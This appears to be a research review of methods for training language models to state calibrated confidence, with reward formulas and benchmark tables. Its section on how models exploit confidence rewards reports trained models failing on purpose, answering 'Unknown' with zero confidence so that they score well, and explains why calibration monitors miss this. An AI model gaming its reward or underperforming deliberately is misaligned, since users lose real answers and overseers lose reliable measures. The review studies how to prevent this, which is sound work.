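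The trilemma also assumes that calibration means an accurate report on each individual task. If reported confidence only has to match the success rate on average, the trilemma disappears. An agent with an average success rate of 0.85 could report 0.85 every time, pass a threshold of 0.8 every time, and have an expected calibration error of zero. Lovén and colleagues point out that such reports defeat the purpose of the threshold, since they carry no information about the task at hand. A routine calibration audit would miss this problem. Even simple exaggeration takes a lot of data to detect. By their bound, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of 0.1 with error rates of 5%, and halving the inflation quadruples that number.

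Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which give up full autonomy. An outside mechanism can enforce honest reporting and pass doubtful tasks to a competent delegate, though they assume that such enforcement exists. Alternatively, a separate critic can supply the confidence if its training rewards only accuracy, not approval. The critic must have as much information about the chance of success as the agent does, and small errors matter because the share of bad actions it lets through grows in proportion to its error.

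### What the proofs assume

All these results assume the grader is always right. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in ten, a model that is right half the time will have 55% of its answers marked right, so reporting 55% confidence earns the highest expected reward. Overly strict grading lowers the best confidence to report. *Beyond Binary Rewards* grades some of its reading questions by exact string match, so a correct answer in different words counts as an error, and the trained confidence estimates the chance of matching the string. The grading also determines what counts as honest confidence when a question lacks necessary information. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should then answer "not enough information" with full confidence or speculate with almost none.

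The proofs also assume that each question has one answer, marked entirely right or entirely wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a paper about training models to reason over distributions of answers, describes the optimal response under these rewards as the single most probable answer with a calibrated confidence. If a patient has a 40% chance of one disease and a 35% chance of another, the best response is to name the first disease with 40% confidence, and mentioning the second would not increase the reward.

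Even if a reward makes honest confidence the best strategy, training may not reach that optimum. Wu and colleagues' explicit thresholds gave the right incentives in theory, but their model failed to learn from them. Conversely, a hackable reward does no harm if training never finds the strategy that exploits it.

The expected reward is an average over the training questions, so two models can both reach the maximum and still output very different confidences on other kinds of questions, whatever f and g are. After training on one set of reading questions, the model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* had an expected calibration error of 0.03 on questions from that set and an average of 0.21 across six other sets.

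## Training experiments: teaching models to state calibrated confidence

Most chatbots are trained partly on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. If the reward model gives extra points for sounding confident, the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

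Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor responses that state high confidence, using about 3,000 pairs of better and worse responses. They added a line to each response stating a random confidence out of 10, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They then gave the reward model ArmoRM two copies of the same response that differed only in this number. The high-confidence copy scored higher 97% of the time for the better responses and 87% of the time for the worse ones. With no confidence line, ArmoRM scored the better response in a pair higher 92% of the time. This fell to 41% when the better response stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence. The bias was weaker in a second model, Tulu 2, which scored the high-confidence copy higher about 60% of the time.

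### Two corrections to training from human feedback

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each training pair has a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, and each response appears once with a high confidence and once with a low one. If R is the reward model's score, the loss is

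$$L = -\log\sigma\big(R(y_+,\text{high})-R(y_+,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_-,\text{low})-R(y_-,\text{high})\big)$$

so high confidence should raise the score of a good response and lower the score of a bad one. The retraining worked only in part. For rejected responses, the high-confidence copy won 94% of comparisons before it and 38% after. For preferred responses, the figure fell from 97% to 64%, although it should have stayed high.

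PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the confidence line, gets a score r̂ for the bare answer, and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9 and loses 0.8 if it stated 0.1. For an answer one point below average, the signs are reversed. Because the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, the highest reward always comes from stating 0 or 1, so PPO-C is not a proper scoring rule. PPO-M also doesn't tie a stated confidence of 7 to being right 70% of the time.

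Neither method needs answers marked right or wrong. Leng and colleagues tested both on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using six question sets and two prompt styles, for 24 comparisons with ordinary PPO. PPO-M had a lower ECE in 23 and PPO-C in all 24. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 with written reasoning had an ECE of 0.26 after ordinary PPO, 0.19 after PPO-M and 0.15 after PPO-C, and its accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher with the new methods. Discrimination improved much less. AUROC fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons for PPO-M and in 8 for PPO-C, and it never reached 0.70. Much of the gain in calibration may therefore come from lower confidence overall rather than from better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

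### Rewarding calibration directly

When a program can check the answers, a developer can reward calibration without relying on human preferences. *Beyond Binary Rewards* uses the reward y − (c − y)², whose incentives are derived in the previous section, in a method it calls reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The standard alternative, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards only correctness.

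The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model not fine-tuned as an assistant. It was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages. Each question came with eight passages, which included both of the needed passages for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has no critic. It samples a group of responses to each question, here 32, and reinforces those that earn a higher reward than the group's average.

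The four comparison methods used the RLVR model's answers but computed confidence differently. Two used a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that read the question and the full solution, one trained to minimize log loss and the other squared error. The third used a linear probe on the RLVR model's final layer, and the fourth used the average probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives results on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both passages present, and averages over six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

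| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Classifier, log loss | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Classifier, squared error | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
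| Linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Answer token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 while lowering accuracy by less than a point. Token probability ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR, though the gap of 0.03 is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. Token probability was poorly calibrated because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, then assigns the words of that answer a probability close to 1. Platt scaling could correct this on HotpotQA, but it could not improve the ranking on held-out questions with passages missing, where the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.61 while RLCR reached 0.80.

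On the other sets, RLCR had the best average AUROC, but its ECE of 0.21 was still large, and the errors ran in both directions. The model must have been overconfident on SimpleQA, where it got 12% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.34, and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30. Its confidence varied less between easy and hard sets than its accuracy did. RLVR had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA only because it stated nearly full confidence on every set and most of its answers on this one were right. The squared-error classifier's low scores gave it an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.63 on GSM8K, where 80% of the answers were right.

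Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the RLVR model was prompted to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Training answers and confidence together also seems to help. When the researchers applied a calibration reward only to the finished RLVR model's analysis and confidence, the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was just 0.53.

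### Mathematics

A second experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* used 15,000 mathematics problems, and this time the separate classifiers did better than RLCR. On three mathematics datasets, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with RLVR. RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifiers had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). The RLCR model's analyses of its mathematics were often generic and did not refer to any particular step.

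To improve them, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of critiques written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then applied RLCR. This raised the AUROC to 0.78 and lowered the ECE to 0.08. But accuracy on non-mathematical questions dropped to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, and the model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%.

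### Results from other groups

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with both RLVR and RLCR and found that how much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the model. Compared with RLVR, it lost 0.6 points on Qwen3-8B, 2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and more than 7 points on a version of Llama 8B. They also confirmed that classifiers do well on questions similar to their training data. On Qwen3-8B, a separately trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 on mathematics, compared with 0.76 for RLCR. On other subjects, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.57, below RLCR's 0.66.

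Their own method has the model state a second confidence, r, in its reasoning, alongside the confidence c in its answer. The reward is reduced by a multiple of (c − r)² when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. The Llama model's accuracy recovered by more than 4 points, and the ECE on unfamiliar subjects fell from 0.28 to 0.19. However, the extra penalty changes which c maximizes the reward. If both multiples are 1 and c and r are based on the same information, the best c is p/(1 + p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is 0.4 when p is 0.5. A reward that favors understating confidence will lower the ECE wherever models are overconfident, even if the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same. On unfamiliar subjects, the AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, rose by 0.03 for one model and not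 at all for the other two.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer an explanation for the errors that remain. Before any calibration training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already tries. If πᵢ is the probability of stating the i-th confidence value, uᵢ its expected reward and J the average reward, the gradient that makes this value more likely is

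$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where ηᵢ is the value's logit. A model that states 0.3 only once in a hundred responses gets a very weak push toward 0.3, even where 0.3 is exactly right. After RLCR on Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 10 points lower.

To fix this, they add a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and give each one a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result. If the model solves a question 20% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.1, so the average across all its responses is still 0.2. The training set contains equally many responses for each target value, so the model is trained on the whole scale. The added fine-tuning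 lowered the ECE after RLCR from 14% to 9% on mathematics and from 31% to 18% on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. It also improved calibration with all four of the other confidence rewards they tried.

### Thresholds, stated confidence and the critic

Wu and colleagues compared three ways of teaching Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, when to decline to answer. All training used mathematics problems. The first method put explicit thresholds in the prompt, and the previous section described its failure. The model also declined too often even when errors carried no penalty, which made it less accurate than ordinary training did. They attribute this to the noise of learning one policy for many penalties.

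In the other two designs, the model always answers, and the user then applies a threshold to a confidence score. The score is either a confidence the model states, trained with the same squared-error reward as RLCR, or the output of the critic that PPO already trains. The table shows results for both on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The ECE here smooths over nearby confidence values instead of using bins.

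| Source of confidence | BeyondAIME accuracy | AUROC | ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Stated, after training | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 6% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Critic's value | 39% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 3% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, stated when asked | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 44% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

Neither method reduced accuracy on BeyondAIME compared with training on correctness alone, which reached 36%. The critic was much better calibrated than stated confidence on that benchmark, but each method was better calibrated on one of two easier competition sets, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The critic's calibration transferred less well to SimpleQA than that of stated confidence, although the critic ranked answers slightly better.

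Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new domains, and they note that their small model's calibration error on SimpleQA matches that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about 0.45. The improvement in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 supports some transfer. The match in calibration error is less impressive, because the small model's error of 0.46 means that its stated confidence averaged about 50% while its accuracy was 6%.

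The critic also produces a value at every token. In the examples that Wu and colleagues examined, this value dropped when the model's reasoning ran into a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that caused it. It also dropped when the model resorted to guessing or was running out of space. A prediction of final success should behave this way, but as a result the critic is a poor guide to which step is wrong.

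### Entropy as the teacher

The methods so far learn from whether answers were right. Jenane and colleagues instead train a model to state an uncertainty that comes from the spread of its own samples. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers each question several times, and a separate step turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A matrix records how similar each pair of answers is. With the matrix scaled so that its eigenvalues λᵢ sum to 1, the uncertainty is its von Neumann entropy:

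$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

If ten answers all mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the entropy is 0. If all ten are unrelated, each eigenvalue is 0.1 and the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. This measure accounts for partial similarity between answers, so unlike semantic entropy, it doesn't require sorting them into groups.

Platt scaling then converts the entropy into a probability of error, u*. In training, the model sees a question and a finished answer, reflects briefly, and states its own probability of error u. The reward is

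$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\ |u - u^*|)$$

so anything within 0.05 of the target earns the maximum. The answers stay fixed, which means that the model can't raise its reward by answering worse. The absolute difference would be a bad choice if the target were the outcome itself, since the best report would then be 0 or 1. It works here because the target is already a probability.

On held-out trivia questions, the ECE was 7.2% with the entropy targets and 15.7% with a squared-error reward based on right and wrong answers. The AUROC was 82% and 83%, respectively. On GSM8K, which neither model had trained on, the gap in ECE was far larger, as the first section reported. One plausible reason is that the entropy targets are less noisy, since a question with a 30% chance of error gets a target near 0.3 instead of a 0 or a 1. But the evidence covers only one model and one unfamiliar subject. The squared-error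 reward also trained only the confidence, not the answers, so the comparison doesn't test full RLCR.

The trained model needs only one response to estimate confidence, while its teacher needed many, but it also learns to miss the errors its teacher misses. When a misconception appears in every sample, the target is the usual error rate for questions on which all samples agree. The target is also the same for every answer to a question, so it cannot teach the model to tell good answers to that question from bad ones.

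Agreement between samples can also serve as the training target. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning on such targets, with GPT-4.1 grouping free-text answers by meaning. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained to state confidence from that agreement reached 0.774. The stated confidence required a tenth as much sampling as the agreement score and did better than the entropy of a single pass, which had an AUROC of 0.701. However, the preregistered version of the experiment had failed, and the method that worked was a fix made afterwards. The target can also come from a probe. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) presents a method that calibrates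 a probe and then fine-tunes a reasoning model to state the probe's score. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards consistency together with correctness, so that the spread of the answers becomes the confidence signal in place of a stated number.

### Model size, open-ended tasks and imperfect graders

In most of these experiments, training improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Lee and Lee's Llama model was the clearest exception. Tan and colleagues found that badly designed rewards reduce accuracy, mostly on harder questions.

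All of the trained models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may start with better confidence estimates, which would leave less room for improvement, or they may be better at finding loopholes in a reward. GPT-5's AUROC of 0.71 on BeyondAIME suggests that frontier models' confidence estimates could still improve, at least on hard mathematics.

The tasks were also easy to grade, with short answers that a program or another model could compare with a reference. An essay or a medical consultation has no single outcome y to put into the reward. Wu and colleagues worked with longer answers by training the model to attach a confidence to each step of a solution. They used the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the final answer, and checked only that answer when computing the reward. Measured against GPT-5's judgments of the individual steps, the AUROC rose from 0.62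 to 0.79, but the ECE was still 0.26. The answers were also still mathematical solutions with a final result that could be checked. PPO-M and PPO-C can train on open-ended conversations, but they use a reward model's preference as a substitute for correctness, and Leng and colleagues measured calibration only on questions with known answers.

Grading errors caused problems even on short answers. In the mathematics experiment of *Beyond Binary Rewards*, mistakes by the automatic checker could make training unstable, so the researchers kept only problems with numerical answers. On HotpotQA, the exact string matching mentioned in the previous section could reward the wrong confidence. For a question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. Because the strings differ, a confidence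 of zero would have earned a higher reward.

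## Training experiments: how models exploit confidence rewards

Training runs are needed to find out whether models hack confidence rewards in practice. Tan and colleagues ran the broadest test. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with 13 rewards on each of four question sets, and repeated part of the experiment with Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. Two of the sets, BigMath and DeepMath, contain mathematics problems. The other two are HotpotQA, which provides ten passages per question, and a modified version that removes two of those passages at random. Questions in the modified version are easy if both passages needed for the answer remain, medium if one remains, and hard if neither does, in which case the model has to answer from memory.

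Qwen 2.5 was told in its prompt that higher confidence raises the score of a right answer and lowers the score of a wrong one, and was instructed to maximize its score, so it did not have to infer how the scoring worked.

### Rewards for calibration alone

When squared error or log loss was the only reward for the answer and its confidence, Qwen 2.5's accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets. It got no more than 3 answers in 10,000 right at any level of difficulty. Qwen 3 4B did almost the same, and the form of its non-answers depended on the material. After training with log loss on the modified HotpotQA, a second model classified 84% of its replies as implying that there was too little information to answer. On DeepMath, almost none of its replies implied this, and more than 99% were refusals of some other kind.

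A model that already answers well can still learn to exploit a confidence reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* took its finished RLVR model, which answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and trained it further on squared error alone. Accuracy fell to zero on HotpotQA and averaged zero across the six other datasets, because the model had learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

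Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, found a similar collapse in a model that states its confidence before it answers. They trained it for one pass through the data on correctness, then for another on confidence alone. In the second pass, the confidence reward rose while the replies became much shorter. On one test question, the model had to find x given that the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) are parallel. It stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context, instead of giving the answer, −2.

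Their remedy is to train both at once and keep the two rewards apart. For each question the model writes a group of responses, and the share of right answers in the group, p̂, becomes the target for the stated confidence s:

$$r_{\text{answer}} = y, \qquad r_{\text{confidence}} = -(s - \hat p)^2$$

The first reward affects only the answer tokens, and the second affects only the confidence tokens. Models trained this way kept answering. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 47.9% on mathematics, compared with 50.2% after training on correctness alone. However, two of the four test sets in that average have only 30 questions each, and four questions on those sets account for more than the whole gap. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did lose accuracy on programming tasks, scoring 47% instead of 57%.

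Li and colleagues' failed run doesn't establish that confidence must be trained together with answers. Its second pass also lacked any reward for correctness, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training order from that of the missing reward. In an experiment from the previous section, *Beyond Binary Rewards* also trained confidence after answers without a correctness reward, but applied the calibration reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The order of training therefore seems harmless in itself, and the damage comes from a calibration reward that can change the answer.

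### Rewards that count correctness too little

Adding one point for a right answer restores the incentive to answer correctly, but in theory this is sometimes not enough. With a doubled squared-error penalty, a model earns more reward by failing on purpose than by trying whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With log loss, the threshold is about 65%. The table gives Qwen 2.5's accuracy in percent after training with each reward. In the last row, c is the stated confidence.

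| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4 | 32.3 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Calibration only, either rule | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 95.3 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
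| Correctness with log loss | 93.9 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness with log loss, scaled down | 95.0 | 31.4 | 53.3 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 95.3 | 31.2 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| c if right, c + ln(1 − c) if wrong | 95.1 | 31.7 | 33.1 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 19.2 | 64.4 |

On the modified HotpotQA, the doubled penalty reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model chooses which questions to fail. The squared-error reward at its normal weight, which is non-hackable, kept accuracy within a point of training on correctness alone. On DeepMath, the doubled penalty led the model to give up on every question. Tan and colleagues found that by the end of training it was giving replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

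On the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 3 4B trained with the doubled penalty abstained on 3% of easy questions and 53% of hard ones. When trained on correctness alone, it abstained on 0.2% of easy questions and 6% of hard ones.

Not all of this abstention is hacking. The hard questions lack both passages needed to answer them, and a user might well prefer "not enough information" to a guess that is right one time in five. Before training, the model already abstained on 27% of these questions. Training with the non-hackable squared-error reward left that rate almost unchanged, at 25%, while training on correctness alone nearly eliminated abstention. The loss of accuracy on easy questions, which include both passages, is stronger evidence of harm.

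### When models miss the exploit

In the table, the doubled penalty did almost no damage on BigMath or the original HotpotQA, where Qwen 2.5 can reach about two-thirds accuracy. On the two sets that it damaged, the model reaches only 42%. This pattern loosely fits the theory, since a model that is usually right has little to gain from failing. But the theory doesn't explain the hard third of BigMath, where the model was right only 32% of the time. Failing should have increased its reward on many of those questions, yet its accuracy hardly moved. The model may have learned a habit of trying on the easier questions and carried it over to the hard ones. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

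The effect also depends on the model. In theory, log loss should encourage failure more than the doubled penalty does, because it makes failing the higher-reward option on more questions. Results for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 on the modified HotpotQA matched this prediction, but Gemma's did not. Gemma's accuracy was 42% with log loss, slightly higher than with a reward for correctness alone, but only 30% with the doubled penalty.

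*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested log loss in two settings and got opposite results. The first was a guessing game designed to expose the problem. Five options have unknown probabilities, and the model sees up to five past draws and predicts the next one. If every set of probabilities is equally likely, even five identical draws leave only a 60% chance that the next will match. An honest attempt needs a chance of about 65% to earn more reward than a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Qwen2.5-7B trained on 10,000 of these tasks. With log loss, it soon answered nearly every one with −1, an invalid option, and a confidence of 0, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. With the squared-error reward, it got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02. The best possible accuracy would be about 33% under the same assumption, so this model did not lose accuracy by giving up too early.

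The exploit was easy to find in this game because the prompt gave a model that was "really unsure" the option of −1 with a confidence of 0. This makes the squared-error result more impressive and the log-loss result less impressive.

The second setting was the paper's main HotpotQA experiment, rerun with log loss. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with squared error, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 1,000 questions. The model showed no sign of hacking, but one such run doesn't show that a hackable reward is safe. On very similar training questions, log loss cut the accuracy of Tan and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 from 42% to under 10%. Their model was less than half the size and trained for more steps, and either difference could explain why the results differed.

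### Making log loss safe

Log loss collapsed on DeepMath even though Tan and colleagues kept confidence away from 0 and 1, limiting it to between 1/202 and 201/202 in every run.

The version that worked also divided the log terms by ln 202. The reason is the best-effort condition, which has to hold at the lowest allowed confidence. If k is the weight on log loss and a is the lowest confidence, this requires

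$$1 + k \ln a \;\ge\; k \ln(1-a), \qquad \text{or} \qquad k \,\ln\frac{1-a}{a} \le 1$$

If the lowest allowed confidence is a = 1/202, the weight k can be at most about 0.19, which is almost exactly 1/ln 202. At full weight (k = 1), the lowest allowed confidence would rise to about 0.27, and the model could not report anything lower even for an answer that was almost certainly wrong. Clipping is therefore useful only if the weight is small enough.

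The scaled version matched the accuracy of correctness-only training on DeepMath and the modified HotpotQA, where the full-weight version had reduced accuracy most, but its calibration was worse. On BigMath, its confidence was 5 points too high on average, compared with 2 points for the squared-error reward, and 30 points too high on the hard problems.

### A safe reward that still lost accuracy

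The last reward in the first table meets all the conditions for being non-hackable, and on DeepMath it still lost 16 points of accuracy overall. It sits at one end of a spectrum that Tan and colleagues constructed. The rewards along it differ in the weight w(t) that they give to each abstention threshold t. Up to a constant factor, their two families use the weights

$$w_{\text{over}}(t) = \frac{1-t}{1+kt}, \qquad w_{\text{under}}(t) = \frac{1-t}{1+k(1-t)}$$

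At k = 0, both families give the squared-error reward. As k grows, the first puts increasing weight on thresholds near zero and approaches the plain correctness reward, so the penalty for overconfidence shrinks. The second approaches the reward that weights all thresholds equally, which failed on DeepMath.

The next table lists the rewards in order, from most overconfident results to most underconfident. It shows Qwen 2.5's average confidence minus its accuracy, in percentage points, and the last column gives its accuracy on DeepMath.

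| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Accuracy on DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +32 | +57 | +55 | +33 | 42% |
| Overconfident family, k = 1,000 | +18 | +8 | +23 | +33 | 42% |
| Overconfident family, k = 4 | +4 | +1 | +1 | +13 | 43% |
| Overconfident family, k = 1 | +2 | −3 | +12 | +16 | 41% |
| Correctness minus squared error | +2 | −1 | +6 | +12 | 41% |
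| Underconfident family, k = 1 | +2 | +2 | +8 | +12 | 42% |
| Underconfident family, k = 4 | −4 | −4 | +6 | +11 | 39% |
| Equal weights | +1 | −3 | +5 | +11 | 26% |

The models in the top two rows are clearly the most overconfident. Below them, overconfidence follows no clear order, and on HotpotQA even the reward at the underconfident end of the spectrum left the model 11 points overconfident. The choice of reward within the middle of the spectrum seems to matter less than the theory might suggest.

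The accuracy column may reflect how small these rewards are for right answers given with low confidence. At a stated confidence of 0.1, a right answer gets 0.76 with the overconfident reward (k = 1,000), 0.19 with squared error, and 0.10 with equal weights. Qwen 2.5 was right only 16% of the time when reinforcement learning on DeepMath began. If it stated a confidence of 0.16, its expected reward would be 0.16 under correctness alone, 0.026 with squared error, and 0.014 with equal weights.

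The training setup may have weakened the incentive further. Well-formatted output earned up to 2.8 points whether or not the answer was correct, including a bonus for keeping the answer short. A long attempt that ran out of space could therefore lose more points than a correct answer would gain. Both explanations are guesses about a single run. With Qwen 3 4B, the equal-weights reward reached 74% on DeepMath, one of the better results.

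### Which safeguards have evidence

Monitoring calibration will not catch confidence reward hacking, because hacking improves it. These are Qwen 2.5's results on the whole of the modified HotpotQA:

| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error | 42% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 29% | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
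| Correctness with log loss | 10% | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The model with the worst answers has the best calibration and discrimination, because a reply of "Unknown" is easy to label as wrong. Accuracy minus the Brier score, which equals the average squared-error reward, ranks the three models correctly.

Overall accuracy can also hide a drop on hard questions if most of the test questions are easy. For Qwen 3 4B on the modified HotpotQA, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy on easy questions by less than 2 points, which a developer might dismiss as noise, but it lowered accuracy on hard questions from 21% to 14%. Calibration should also be measured separately for easy and hard questions. After training with the ordinary squared-error reward on BigMath, Qwen 2.5 had an overall ECE of just 0.02 because its 9 points of underconfidence on easy problems largely canceled out its 19 points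 of overconfidence on hard ones.

The evidence is strongest for making the correctness term large enough. Tan and colleagues used each of seven non-hackable confidence rewards to train on seven combinations of model and question set. Only one of these 49 runs, the equal-weights run on DeepMath, ended more than 5 points below training on correctness alone. Seven of the 14 runs with too small a correctness term fell that far below. None of the seven runs that used log loss with both clipping and scaling did.

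Smaller differences between rewards deserve little trust, because the results include only one figure for each combination, without error bars. The models usually answered each test question 16 times, which reduces the noise in measuring a trained model but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. The results for Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath suggest that runs could differ a lot. Accuracy was 45% with correctness alone and 79% with full-weight log loss, the opposite of what hacking would produce. Tan and colleagues attribute the irregular results on DeepMath to badly formatted output.

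There is less evidence for the other safeguards. Not applying the calibration reward to the answer tokens prevented a collapse in a single comparison on one 7-billion-parameter model. Joint training has worked in several models, but always alongside a correctness reward, so its own effect is unknown.

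## Benchmarks: stated confidence, token probability, agreement and ensembles

Developers who use an existing model often can't retrain it to state calibrated confidence, so they must choose among the scores they can get from it as it is. A fair comparison applies every method to the same stored answers. If each method is tested with its own prompt and new answers, a good result may only mean that the mistakes in its answers were easier to spot.

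*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The prompts and sampling procedures differed between methods, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged from 65% to 78% depending on the method. The methods therefore had to separate right answers from wrong ones in different sets of answers.

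### The 685,000-response benchmark

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, generated 685,000 responses from 12 models and ran four methods on the same stored responses. A separate experiment on token probabilities adds base models, which have only learned to predict text, for a total of up to 20 models.

The seven datasets (counting the easy and hard parts of one science exam as one) range from school arithmetic to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each dataset contributed 250 questions, and the models wrote ten responses to every prompt. Responses averaged 286 tokens on the simplest arithmetic dataset and 2,403 on GPQA. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged separately whether each of the four options was correct, so one question produced 40 responses.

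| Method | How it scores a response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The model states a probability after its response | A few high values dominated, with little relation to accuracy |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | Close to 1 for many models, right or wrong |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Compares each token with likely alternatives that would change the meaning, then multiplies the results | Close to 0 for long responses |
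| Answer consistency | Share of the ten responses that reach the same conclusion | Accuracy rose with agreement across models and datasets |

Claim-conditioned probability failed because it multiplies token confidences, which makes the scores of long responses tiny. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a confidence of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004. Its inventors designed the method for single claims, so this result is weak evidence about scores that correct for length. Verbalized confidence did somewhat better with gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight reasoning models, on the hardest questions.

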